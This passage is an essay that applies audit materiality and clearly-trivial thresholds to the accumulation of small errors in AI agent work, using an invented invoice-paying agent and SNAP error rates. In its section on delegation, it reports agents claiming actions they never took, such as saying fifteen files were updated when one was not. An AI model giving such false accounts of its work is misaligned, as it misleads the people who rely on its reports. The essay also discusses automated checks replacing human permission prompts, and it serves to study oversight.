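# Performance materiality, clearly trivial thresholds and the adding up of small errors in AI agent work

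## Why small errors have to be counted together

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements, which report what the company earned, spent, owns and owes. Auditors accept that small errors will remain in the statements, but they limit the total. A similar problem arises when people give routine work to AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Each error in an agent's work can be too small to matter on its own, but the errors can still add up to a serious total. Auditing standards cover financial statements, not the work of AI agents, so applying the auditor's method to agents is an argument by analogy.

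### What an audit promises

An audit is meant to give investors, lenders and other readers more confidence in the accounts, according to *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has prepared its accounts correctly "in all material respects", and needs reasonable assurance before giving it. *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, describes this as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. An auditor can follow every rule and still miss a large error, especially if someone has used forgery or collusion to hide it. An auditor who concludes that material errors remain gives a qualified opinion, or an adverse one if the errors are also pervasive.

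Auditors call such an error a *misstatement*. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports for an item and what the accounting rules require. The difference may be in the item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure, and it may come from error or fraud. A clerk who enters $1,000 for an $800 bill creates a misstatement. So does a finance director who leaves a required note out of the accounts.

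*Overall materiality* is the amount above which one would reasonably expect misstatements, alone or together, to influence the decisions of people who use the financial statements. Auditors typically set it by taking a percentage of a chosen benchmark and writing down their reasons. FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the standard on materiality, gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a profit-making manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or total expenses for a not-for-profit body. At 5%, a company with a pre-tax profit of $1 million has an overall materiality of $50,000.

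The percentage is only a starting point, because it would give a limit near zero for a company that breaks even or whose owner takes out most of the profit as pay. ICAEW therefore describes auditors adding items such as the owner's pay back to profit, averaging several years, or switching to a benchmark such as revenue. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, examined the limits that audit firms had used, as reported to the regulator that inspects auditors of US public companies. The limits moved with income, revenue and assets, in proportions that varied with the client, and did not appear to follow simply from rules of thumb like the 5%. Where auditors had chosen a limit near the top of the normal range, they also worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections, and in extreme cases the clients more often had to restate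 their accounts. This correlation cannot prove that a loose limit lets errors through, though it is what one would expect if it did.

An auditor may also judge a misstatement below the limit to be material because of its nature or the circumstances in which it arose. For instance, readers of accounts may care about a small error in directors' pay even if they would ignore one of the same size in the stationery budget.

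The words "singly or together" in the definition mean that small errors can be material as a group. The FRC warns that an auditor who plans only to catch individually material misstatements overlooks the possibility that many immaterial ones add up to a material total, and leaves no margin for undetected errors. Auditors therefore test against a lower limit, performance materiality, and record all the errors they find except those below a far smaller amount, the clearly trivial threshold.

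### Corrected, uncorrected and undetected errors

A misstatement can have three outcomes, and the best is that the auditor finds it and the company corrects it. The FRC requires auditors to report accumulated misstatements to management and ask management to correct them.

If management refuses to correct a misstatement, the auditor has to understand why, take those reasons into account when judging the financial statements as a whole, inform the people who oversee management (usually the board) and ask again for the correction. A misstatement that the auditor has listed and the company has not corrected is an *uncorrected misstatement*.

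Other errors go undetected. Auditors examine samples, so they may not select the document that contains an error. They may also select that document and misread it.

Only correction takes an error out of the accounts. What remains for the reader is therefore

remaining misstatement = uncorrected misstatements + undetected misstatements,

and the auditor can list only the first of the two amounts. It follows that a list of known errors can stand below overall materiality while the true total stands above it. The FRC makes the same point about timing: once the accumulated total approaches materiality, the risk may already be too high that undetected errors would carry it over. The auditor must then consider whether to change the audit plan, before the known errors have reached the limit by themselves.

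### Agents, runs and delegated tasks

An *AI agent* pairs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools. Tools are functions that fetch information, such as reading an email, or change something in the world, such as making a bank transfer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes the loop they work in. A control program gives the model the task and a history of what it has done. The model outputs the next tool call, the result goes into the history, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete.

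A *run*, often called a "trajectory" in research papers, is the full sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. A run that pays a supplier might involve opening an email, reading the attached bill, looking up the order, entering an amount and sending the money. If the agent misreads the amount on the bill, the error carries into every later step that uses that figure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that mistakes "can propagate and compound" when an agent acts over many turns. The article also distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

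A *delegated task* is a piece of work that a person hands to an agent without checking every step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" in a fuller sense, in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass to the agent with the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) stresses the agent's discretion. People give short, incomplete instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose the actions and decide how to report back.

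A person who delegates usually sees the result and little of what led to it, mostly because watching each step would use up the time that delegation was meant to save. One Reddit user, paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, does watch most of an agent's actions and finds that the work takes several times longer than doing it alone. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person specifies the workflow and verifies the results if needed, but no human takes part in carrying it out. More work gets finished, but the person disengages from the output. The paper recommends verifying selectively, which leaves open how to account for the unverified part.

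Software makers are building this arrangement into their products. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission step by step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 2026 new sessions on several plans start by default in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Its case rests partly on how poorly people supervise single steps. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though this alone is weak evidence because most prompts were probably harmless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The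 automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but neither limitation easily explains the decline within a session. The replacement check screens for dangerous actions, not incorrect figures. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem more willing to question a whole plan than one more step.

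Looking only at the result is more harmful because agents' accounts of their work can be unreliable. In one case collected by Mittal and colleagues, a user later discovered that the agent had never updated one of fifteen files, although it had reported doing so. The researchers found 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts, and 10.3% of them concerned agents that reported actions they had not taken. This figure is a share of complaints, not a failure rate per task.

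Memory is also a weak substitute for a record. When the same researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and their answers covered 14 of the study's 23 categories. When participants were then shown concrete scenarios, they recognised all 23 from experience. The number of people who named a type of failure unaided was unrelated to the number who had encountered it. Participants also rated more severe failures as harder to notice. The study relied on self-report and dealt with agents' conduct, not small numerical errors, but it still gives managers reason to doubt that they will remember last spring's slips.

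### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company with a pre-tax profit of $1 million uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Each invoice is a delegated task with its own run. The company records whatever the agent pays as a cost, so a $200 overpayment overstates costs and understates profit by $200.

| The invoice agent (invented figures) | |
|---|---|
| Invoices in a year | 6,000 |
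| Average invoice | $800 |
| Total value of invoices | $4.8 million |
| Invoices overpaid | 5%, or 300 |
| Average overpayment | $200 |
| Overall materiality | $50,000 |
| Performance materiality | $37,500 |
| Clearly trivial threshold | $2,500 |

The 300 overpayments average $200 and total $60,000, which is $10,000 above overall materiality. The average overpayment is only 1/250 of overall materiality and less than a tenth of the clearly trivial threshold, so anyone who judged the errors one at a time would dismiss all of them. A manager who compared the total with the company's spending might also dismiss it, because $60,000 is only 1.25% of $4.8 million, although it is 6% of the profit.

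The errors add up in full because they all change profit in the same direction. If the agent had underpaid some suppliers and overpaid others, part of the effect on profit would have cancelled out.

Casual checking would not reliably reveal the problem. A manager who opened ten invoices at random would find no errors about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). A manager who did find an overpayment would see that it was only $200, recover it and not look for others.

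Suppose the company's reviewers find 60 of the 300 overpayments during the year and the company corrects 40 of them, which removes $8,000 of error. The other 20, worth $4,000, stay in the books as uncorrected misstatements, and 240 more, worth $48,000, remain undetected. The accounts are still wrong by $52,000, which is more than overall materiality, but the list of known, uncorrected errors totals $4,000.

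The timing of the count matters as much as the size of the total. If the errors are spread evenly over the year, the agent overpays 25 invoices a month and adds $5,000 to the total. Without corrections, the total reaches $50,000 at the end of October and passes it in November. Counting the errors in June could prompt someone to repair the agent or check more of its work, but waiting until after the year's end would mostly just show how much had been overpaid.

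The errors in this example are easier to add up than those in much real agent work, because they are all in dollars. The mistakes of an agent that edits files or summarises documents have no such common unit. Even when errors can be added, we still need to know how small ones accumulate, within a single run and across thousands of delegated tasks, and what record would show a reviewer that the total was nearing the limit while there was still time to act.

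## How performance materiality leaves room for undetected errors

The invoice agent's undetected overpayments came to $48,000, twelve times the amount on the company's list of uncorrected errors. Auditors allow for undetected errors when they plan their tests by using performance materiality instead of overall materiality.

### The definition and its variants

The FRC's current version of the international standard ISA 320 defines *performance materiality* as the amount or amounts an auditor sets below overall materiality "to reduce aggregation risk to an appropriately low level". *Aggregation risk* is the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed overall materiality.

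The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 320 Materiality in planning and performing an audit*, which applied to accounting periods beginning between December 2010 and June 2016, already described the same probability in full, without the newer term. The AUASB, the Australian standard setter, now also uses both definitions. None of these texts specifies a number for "appropriately low", so each auditor has to decide how much risk to accept.

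Auditors of US public companies use the term *tolerable misstatement* for much the same thing as performance materiality. *AS 2105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires them to determine it for individual accounts and disclosures. It must be below overall materiality, and low enough that uncorrected and undetected misstatements are unlikely to add up to a material total. For other US audits, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) replaced that term with performance materiality, according to *Clarified auditing standards*, a note from Colombia's institute of public accountants (INCP).

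International standards use "tolerable misstatement" more narrowly, to mean performance materiality applied to one sampling test. CEAOB (2022), the committee of European audit regulators, notes in a survey of materiality that the amount for a single test may be equal to or lower than performance materiality. The examples below use the same amount for both.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (June 2026), which federal auditors use, describes a variant of performance materiality in which the auditor allocates a portion of materiality to line items, accounts, disclosures and classes of transactions. It also divides what may still be wrong at the end of an audit into uncorrected misstatements, untested amounts and "audit precision", which is roughly the uncertainty left in the tests. The division is useful because it distinguishes errors in amounts the auditor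 did not test from errors the tests missed.

### Why overall materiality is a poor target for testing

Suppose the auditor of the company with the invoice agent tests supplier payments, payroll and sales, looking in each for misstatements of $50,000 or more. Each area contains only $20,000 of error, so the auditor correctly finds none. But if all three errors overstate profit, the total that readers of the accounts rely on is wrong by $60,000. The tests didn't detect this because each covered only one area.

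Undetected errors in even one area can push the total above overall materiality. If overall materiality is $50,000, a test designed to detect that much error has a fair chance of missing $30,000. If it does, and the auditor has listed $25,000 of uncorrected misstatements from other areas, the true total is $55,000, but the listed total is only half of overall materiality.

Testing to $37,500 catches more medium-sized errors because the tests are more sensitive. Also, when a test finds nothing, the auditor can reasonably believe that the area contains less than $37,500 of error, which leaves at least $12,500 for known errors and for mistakes in other areas.

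That margin could still prove too small. Three areas might each contain $30,000 of undetected error, for a total of $90,000. Auditors can usually treat this as unlikely, because errors seldom come close to the limit in every area at once and some cancel out. That assumption is weaker when the errors have a common cause. If one AI agent handles supplier bills, payroll and sales, and it tends to misread figures, all three areas may be wrong in the same year.

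### How auditors choose the percentage

Auditors call the reduction from overall materiality to performance materiality the "haircut". The invoice agent's performance materiality of $37,500 is 75% of its $50,000 overall materiality, so the haircut is 25%. The FRC states that setting performance materiality "is not a simple mechanical calculation". Auditors have to weigh what they know about the company and the misstatements they found in earlier audits. The PCAOB asks them to consider the cause of those misstatements as well as the amount.

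Auditors who expect to find many errors set performance materiality lower, because they should also expect to miss more. They also set it lower when the company's controls are weak. If nobody at the company compares bills with orders, for example, the auditor's tests are the only check. The large firms that CEAOB surveyed also consider changes in the business, turnover among senior managers and accounting staff, and management's attitude to misstatements.

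Some of these firms turn the factors into rules. Under one guideline, auditors presume that errors are more likely if last year's misstatements, corrected and uncorrected, exceeded 25% of overall materiality. Other guidelines call for auditors to set performance materiality at the low end of the firm's range after fraud, to set it at 50% of overall materiality for a first-year audit, or to consult internally before setting it above 80%.

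For the invoice agent, the 25% trigger would be $12,500. The company's reviewers found 60 overpayments totaling $12,000, just below the trigger, but these were only a fifth of the errors. Three more average-sized overpayments would have put the total above it. Whether errors reach a trigger like this depends on how thoroughly reviewers looked as well as on how much was wrong, so a low count from a light review is poor grounds for setting performance materiality close to overall materiality.

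Corrected errors belong in that count because correcting an error fixes the accounts but not the process that produced it. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), which covered eight firms and 32 audits, noted that many adjusted and unadjusted errors, taken together, are evidence about a company's controls and may call the haircut into question. Some firms required their auditors to consult technical specialists when unadjusted errors came near performance materiality, but had no similar rule for a large number of adjusted errors. A company with poor controls could therefore correct every error its auditor found, year after year, and still keep a small haircut.

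The eight firms permitted overlapping but quite different percentages of overall materiality. Five had ranges from 40% or 50% to 75% or 80%. Another offered a choice of 50% or 75%, one set only a maximum of 70%, and one allowed 50%, 75% or 90%. Three firms recommended a lower figure for first-year audits, which the FRC considered good practice.

CEAOB's members then examined how auditors used such guidance in 495 audits by the four largest networks in 21 European countries. The audits covered financial years ending between December 2018 and December 2020, and the clients were public interest entities, a legal category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers.

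| Firm | Percentages in the firm's guidance | Average used for continuing clients | Average used for first-year audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% or 75% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| B | 50%, 75% or 90% | 76.6% | 68.2% |
| C | No set scale | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| D | 50%, 65% or 75% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

For a company with an overall materiality of $50,000, firm A's averages would mean a performance materiality of about $31,700 for a continuing client and $25,600 for a new one. Firm C's would mean $38,200 and $37,300. On average, then, firm A set a much lower percentage for new clients than for continuing ones, while firm C set nearly the same percentage for both. The audits are now several years old, and CEAOB did not draw a statistical sample and cautions against extrapolating from it.

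### When the figure has to change during an audit

Auditors often set materiality before the year's results are final. The FRC requires them to revise overall materiality if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different amount at the start. If the new amount is lower, they must also decide whether performance materiality and the remaining tests are still suitable.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent turns out to have earned $700,000 before tax instead of $1 million. At 5% of profit, overall materiality falls to $35,000, which is below the $37,500 the auditor has been using for the tests. Keeping the 25% reduction gives a new performance materiality of $26,250. Tests designed for the old figure could now miss a material error, so the auditor has to do more testing.

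Changes outside the accounts can have the same effect. The PCAOB's examples are a new law that changes what investors expect from a disclosure and a major contract that draws attention to one part of the business. In the CEAOB's sample, auditors revisited their materiality levels in 29% of audits.

An unexpected number of errors also weakens the case for the original performance materiality figure, even if profit matches the forecast. The auditor decided how far to set that figure below overall materiality partly by predicting how much would be wrong.

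### What a lower figure does to the work

Performance materiality affects which parts of the accounts an auditor examines. In one CEAOB illustration it is €16.9 million, so the auditor might leave a €15 million balance untested if nothing else about it suggests risk, but has to test a €25 million balance.

Performance materiality can also determine which discrepancies the auditor pursues. In another example, the auditor expects payroll costs of €81.8 million and the company reports €80 million. The auditor can accept the €1.8 million difference without further investigation if performance materiality is €2 million, but has to find out why the figures differ if it is €1.5 million.

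The effect on sample size is the easiest to calculate. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor picks individual dollars from the total and examines the whole invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $1,600 invoice is twice as likely to be picked as an $800 one.

Let *B* be the total value of the invoices and *T* the tolerable misstatement. Suppose that wholly false invoices make up exactly *T* dollars of the total. One randomly picked dollar misses them with probability 1 − *T*/*B*. All of *n* independent picks miss them with probability

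(1 − *T*/*B*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nT*/*B*).

An auditor who wants this probability to be no more than 5% needs *nT*/*B* to be at least −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Rounded, that gives

sample size ≈ 3.0 × *B* ÷ *T*.

The factor of 3.0 gives 95% confidence and assumes the auditor expects no errors. CEAOB's example uses a factor of 2, which by the same reasoning gives about 86% confidence. In that example, the sample for a population of €200 million falls from 80 items to 40 as tolerable misstatement rises from €5 million to €10 million.

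For the invoice agent, with *B* at $4.8 million, the formula gives a sample of 384 items when performance materiality is $37,500 and 576 when it is $25,000. The table compares these samples with one based on overall materiality and shows the chance that each would miss a given amount of wholly false invoices.

| Limit used for the test | Sample size | Chance of missing $50,000 | Chance of missing $30,000 |
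|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (no haircut) | 288 | 4.9% | 16% |
| $37,500 (25% haircut) | 384 | 1.8% | 9% |
| $25,000 (50% haircut) | 576 | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The last column shows the benefit of setting performance materiality below overall materiality. All three samples would probably expose a $50,000 error. The smallest sample would miss a $30,000 error, which is material only when combined with others, about one time in six. The largest sample, which requires checking twice as many invoices, would miss it about one time in 37.

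The agent's actual errors would be easier to find than those the formula is designed to catch. They are small overpayments spread over 300 invoices, so each pick has roughly a 5% chance of landing on one, and a sample of 384 would contain about 19. The formula is designed for a case in which the same $37,500 sits in 47 entirely false invoices of $800 among thousands of correct ones.

Finding 19 errors would settle that something was wrong. It would also show that the auditor should never have planned for zero errors. In CEAOB's simplified formula, the auditor subtracts the expected misstatement from the tolerable misstatement before dividing:

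sample size = confidence factor × *B* ÷ (*T* − expected misstatement).

With a limit of $37,500, the invoice agent's sample rises from 384 to 576 if the expected error is $12,500, and to 1,920 if it is $30,000. As the expected error approaches the limit, the sample grows beyond any practical size. The agent's actual overpayments of $60,000 are well above the limit. No haircut to materiality can make such work acceptable, so the company has to repair the agent and correct its errors first.

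The confidence level an auditor chooses can change the sample size even more than the haircut does. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, published in November 2023, compared the methods of seven large firms. The firms generally wanted 90–95% confidence for the most serious risks, 80–90% for high risks, 70% for medium risks and only 33–50% for low ones. If the invoice sample had to supply all of that confidence, it would need 384 items at 95%, 155 at 70% and 89 at 50%. Auditors can cut the sample further by claiming assurance from other work, such as tests of the company's controls.

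The FRC found that audit teams documented these judgements poorly. Teams that relied on other work usually did not explain why it provided assurance, and some tested too few items to support a conclusion. An auditor can therefore set a cautious performance materiality but lose its benefit by making a generous assumption elsewhere in the calculation.

Under the formula, 95% confidence means that if the error were as large as the limit, 95% of such samples would contain some of it. According to the FRC, auditors interpret the figure as a 95% probability that the balance is free of material misstatement, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. How likely the accounts are to be right also depends on how error-prone the company was to begin with.

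Some allowance for undetected errors is still necessary when software checks every transaction. CEAOB suggests that data analytics can sometimes remove both sampling risk and aggregation risk. Checking every transaction does remove sampling risk, since there is no sample, but it removes aggregation risk only if the check can detect every kind of error. For example, a program that compares each payment with its purchase order will pass an overpayment if the order contains the same wrong amount.

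### Whether looser limits let errors through

The arithmetic implies that a higher limit leads to less testing and more undetected error. The best evidence on whether this happens in practice is a study by Choudhary and colleagues. It concerns overall materiality, the amount from which auditors derive the lower limit. Earlier researchers mostly had to infer auditors' limits from firms' manuals or from the errors companies chose to correct. This study used the actual amounts from the eight largest firms, covering 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients, inspected between 2005 and 2015.

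A dollar amount alone doesn't show whether a limit is loose, because $5 million may be strict for a large bank but far too high for a small manufacturer. The researchers therefore worked out a normal range for clients with different characteristics, checked it against the firms' internal policies, and measured how close each auditor's amount was to the top of that range.

Loose limits went with lighter audits and smaller corrections. This fits the arithmetic, but auditors may also give looser limits to clients with good records, who need less work and have fewer errors to correct. Such clients should also have to restate their accounts less often, yet the study found that clients with the loosest limits restated more often. Good records are therefore a less convincing explanation for the loosest limits, though they may explain many of the others.

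Inspectors had also chosen these audits partly because they looked likely to contain deficiencies. Choudhary and colleagues tested for the resulting bias and found the results reassuring, but they do not rule it out. They also did not study how far below overall materiality auditors set performance materiality. An auditor with a loose overall limit could compensate by setting performance materiality at a low percentage of it, so applying the findings to performance materiality requires an inference. That inference is reasonable if most auditors stay close to a customary percentage.

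### The charge that auditors apply a fixed percentage

Some evidence suggests that auditors do stay close to 75% of overall materiality. Firms B, C and D in CEAOB's survey had different scales for setting performance materiality, or none, yet their averages for continuing clients were all between 72% and 77%. CEAOB remarks that a sceptic might see the 25% reduction as a standard rule, which auditors can justify afterwards because any audit provides enough facts to do so. Auditors at firms A and C used lower percentages for riskier clients, on average, while at firms B and D the assessed risk made almost no difference.

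Mechanical habits also appear when auditors choose items to test. ICAEW's *audit sampling and how to improve it* describes the FRC's finding that auditors rarely record why they select particular large items. Those who do often write only that they chose everything above 50% of performance materiality, with little or no explanation of why 50% is a meaningful cut-off.

In fairness to the firms, an average near 75% can hide a lot of variation. Firm B's average of 76.6% is possible only if some of its auditors departed from 75%. Auditors can also respond to risk in other ways, such as lowering overall materiality or requiring more confidence from their samples, and CEAOB accepts that setting performance materiality below overall materiality is neither their only tool nor their main one. A customary 75% also makes it harder for an auditor under pressure to save hours to justify using 85%.

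CEAOB's own proposals are consistent with this. It suggests that standard setters introduce minimum rules for the haircut and specific guidance for first-year audits, which would give auditors more rules than they have now. Its complaint is best understood as one about percentages that do not change when the risk does. The survey is fairly persuasive on that narrower point, at least for the firms where a new or risky client barely changed the figure. It does not show whether those audits missed more errors, because it did not follow the accounts to see what came to light later.

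The same distinction would apply to a company setting a limit for an AI agent. A newly deployed agent resembles a first-year audit client because its reviewers have no history of its errors and little idea of how it fails. Starting at 50% would give the invoice agent a limit of $25,000 and a sample of 576 invoices. A year of thorough checks with few errors could justify raising the limit to $37,500. Replacing the underlying model would be a good reason to return to $25,000, because the error history would come from a different system.

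## The clearly trivial threshold and the errors it leaves off the list

Auditors find errors of every size, and recording a $3 rounding difference takes more time than the information is worth. Auditing standards therefore let auditors ignore errors below a clearly trivial threshold, which is $2,500 for the invoice agent. This works well when there are few small errors, but hundreds of them can add up to a material total that goes unrecorded.

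### What counts as clearly trivial

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2016) defines "clearly trivial" more narrowly than "not material". A clearly trivial misstatement must be of "a wholly different (smaller) order of magnitude" than a material one, or of a wholly different nature. It must also be plainly inconsequential, both alone and together with others, whether judged by size, nature or circumstances.

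For the company with the invoice agent, a single error of $60,000 would be material. An error of $3,000 would not be, but the auditor would list it because, at 6% of overall materiality, it is above the clearly trivial threshold. The auditor may leave off an error of $200 because it is below the threshold. An order of magnitude usually means a factor of ten, so a threshold at 10% of overall materiality is only just an order of magnitude smaller, while one at 5% is twenty times smaller.

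The auditor must list an item if there is any doubt that it is clearly trivial. The auditor may set the threshold as a dollar amount but must document it. The FRC permits this because the auditor expects that errors below that amount, even added together, clearly would not have a material effect. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on the number of such errors, which a threshold set as a percentage of overall materiality does not take into account.

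Some misstatements, such as a misleading note to the accounts, have no amount to compare with a threshold. Auditors cannot add these up, but they still have to list the ones that aren't trivial and consider them together with the other errors.

### The percentages auditors use

International standards don't tell auditors what to consider when choosing the threshold, so firms have written their own guidance. All eight firms in the FRC's 2017 review set the threshold between 0% and 5% of overall materiality. Thresholds varied a little more among the four large networks surveyed in CEAOB's *Materiality in the Context of an Audit* (2022).

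| Firm | Threshold in the firm's guidance | Amount if overall materiality is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% by default, or lower | $2,500 or less |
| B | 0%, 3%, 5% or 10% | $0, $1,500, $2,500 or $5,000 |
| C | Up to 5% | Up to $2,500 |
| D | 3% to 5% (later "up to 5%") | $1,500 to $2,500 |

Auditors set the threshold at 5% in 84% of the 495 audits that CEAOB examined and at 10% in another 12%. Since 5% is the ceiling at every firm except B, most auditors chose the highest threshold their guidance allowed. CEAOB rarely saw a proper justification for the choice. The FRC found that auditors did not have to consult their firm's technical specialists before going above its range.

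The networks' guidance suggests weighing factors similar to those for performance materiality, including the company's history of misstatements. Error-prone companies would get lower thresholds if auditors followed this guidance, but they apparently seldom do, since nearly all use 5%. An auditor who expected many errors from the invoice agent might cut performance materiality from $37,500 to $25,000 but leave the threshold at $2,500, even though more errors would probably fall below it.

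The customary 5% threshold is easier to defend when an audit finds a dozen small, unrelated errors, because most of them will be well under the threshold and some will offset others.

### How errors below the threshold reach the limit

When the threshold is 5% of overall materiality, 20 errors just below it add up to almost the whole of overall materiality. This is true for a company of any size, because 20 × 5% is 100%. The margin between performance materiality and overall materiality fills much sooner:

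number of errors that fill the margin = (100% − performance materiality %) ÷ threshold %.

If performance materiality is 75% of overall materiality and the clearly trivial threshold is 5%, five errors at the threshold use up the margin between performance and overall materiality. For the invoice agent, five errors of $2,500 use up the $12,500 margin. At a 10% threshold, three errors just below $5,000 would exceed that margin.

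Errors seldom cluster just below a threshold, but a large number of much smaller errors has the same effect. A reviewer who applied the threshold separately to each of the invoice agent's 300 overpayments would list none of them, and $60,000 of error would build up over the year.

If the company's reviewers had applied the threshold this way, they would have recorded none of the 60 overpayments they found, not even the 40 the company corrected. An auditor setting next year's performance materiality would then see no record of past errors.

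A competent auditor is unlikely to make this mistake. Under the FRC's test, errors must be trivial in aggregate to be left off the list, and 300 similar overpayments are not. The FRC also notes that an error may not be isolated, for instance if it arose from a breakdown in the company's controls. An auditor who finds errors in a sample also estimates the total error in the whole population. This estimate, called a *projected misstatement*, would be roughly $60,000 here, far too large to leave off the list. The danger is greater for a company that adopts the dollar threshold without the rest of the method, for example by telling its staff to ignore any discrepancy under $2,500.

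### Setting the threshold by the number of errors

A company could instead decide how much unlisted error it can afford and work backwards to a threshold. Let *M* be the margin between performance materiality and overall materiality, *f* the share of it that unlisted errors may use, and *N* the largest number of small errors the company expects. In the worst case, every error is just below the threshold *t*, and together they come to almost *N* × *t*. To keep that total within the allowance, the company sets

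*t* = *f* × *M* ÷ *N*.

The share *f* is a matter of judgement, but it should be small because the margin must also cover listed errors that nobody corrects and errors that nobody finds. If *f* is a tenth, unlisted errors can total up to $1,250 of the invoice agent's $12,500 margin.

| Small errors expected in a year | Threshold for each error |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $125 |
| 50 | $25 |
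| 300 | $4.17 |
| 600 | $2.08 |

The threshold for the agent's 300 errors is about $4. The customary $2,500 would be too high on this basis even if the company expected only one small error.

The formula is deliberately cautious. If the errors were spread evenly between zero and the threshold, they would average half of it, and the company could double the threshold to about $8. Errors that offset each other would allow a higher threshold, but the agent's overpayments do not offset each other, and no plausible adjustment would bring the threshold near $200.

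Choosing *N* is harder because the company can predict 300 errors in 6,000 invoices only if someone has measured the 5% error rate. If the true rate is 10%, there will be 600 errors, and those below a $4.17 threshold could total almost $2,500, or a fifth of the margin. Doubling the number of invoices at the same error rate would have the same effect, so the company would have to recalculate the threshold whenever it gave the agent more work.

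With a $4 threshold, reviewers would also record almost everything. It is more practical to keep one subtotal for all small errors, add each amount to it without writing up the error separately, and apply the $2,500 threshold to the subtotal. The reviewers in the example found about five overpayments a month, so their subtotal would pass $2,500 at the thirteenth error, in the third month. They would then add a single entry to the list for 13 overpayments totaling $2,600.

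This method doesn't require anyone to predict the number of errors, but the subtotal has to be broad. If the company had 200 suppliers and kept a subtotal for each, the $60,000 would average $300 per supplier, and every subtotal could stay below the threshold. The method also covers only the errors that reviewers find, so it would miss the other 240 overpayments.

### How moving a threshold changes the measured error rate

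The US government uses a comparable threshold in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, which helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and state reviewers recheck a representative sample of cases every month. If a household's benefit was wrong by more than the *tolerance threshold*, the whole difference counts toward the state's payment error rate. Errors at or below the threshold usually do not count.

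In *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Brown (2016) explains that the rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the value of all payments. Errors in opposite directions therefore cannot cancel.

According to the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the program, the threshold was $5 from 1979 to 1999 and $25 for most of the following decade. For fiscal year 2026, it was $58. Since fiscal year 2015, the department has adjusted it every year in line with the Thrifty Food Plan, its estimate of what a low-budget diet costs, so the threshold follows food prices rather than the number of errors.

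For the same set of payments, raising the threshold can only lower the measured error rate or leave it unchanged. Two changes give some idea of how large the effect is:

- In fiscal year 2014, the threshold fell from $50 to $37, and the measured rate rose from 3.20% to 3.66%. Brown reports that the department cited the lower threshold as a key factor. Other policies were changing too, and each year's estimate had a margin of error of up to 0.33 percentage points.
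- In 2009, the threshold rose from $25 to $50 for part of the year, and the rate fell from 5.01% to 4.36%. FRAC (2025), an advocacy group that supports the threshold, estimates that the change reduced the measured rate by 15%.

Small errors may also account for a large share of misspent money. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which criticises the threshold, cites a GAO analysis in which errors below it made up 38% of misspent dollars in 2013. If that share refers to the same payments as the official error rate, counting every error would have raised the 2013 rate from 3.2% to about 5.2%.

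USDA instructs states to report all errors, regardless of amount, and to leave the small ones out only when calculating the rate (*Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*, 2025). The Foundation for Government Accountability is therefore also wrong to claim that states do not report errors below the threshold. Because all errors are reported, researchers can recalculate the rate without the threshold, which makes it much less harmful. Better Government Lab has done so with fiscal 2023 data, comparing thresholds of $54 and $0, and identified 25 states whose share of the program's costs would go up. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that states with high error rates will have to pay up to 15% of benefits, generally starting as soon as October 2027.

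The threshold does not explain the much higher error rates of recent years. USDA (2025) put the national rate for fiscal 2024 at 10.93%, about three times the 2014 figure, even though the threshold had risen to $56 by then. Part of the increase may come from stricter measurement, since the department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the reviews might be understating errors.

A company that tracks an agent's errors could mislead itself by changing its threshold. Suppose that the invoice agent's overpayments total $60,000, that half of them are $100 and half are $300, and that reviewers find them all. With a threshold of $150 for each error, they would report $45,000. With a threshold of $350, they would report nothing. A manager who raised the threshold from one year to the next would therefore see a large improvement even if the agent had overpaid just as much. If the company keeps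 the amounts of all errors, as SNAP does, it can recalculate earlier years using the new threshold.

### Why size alone cannot exempt an error

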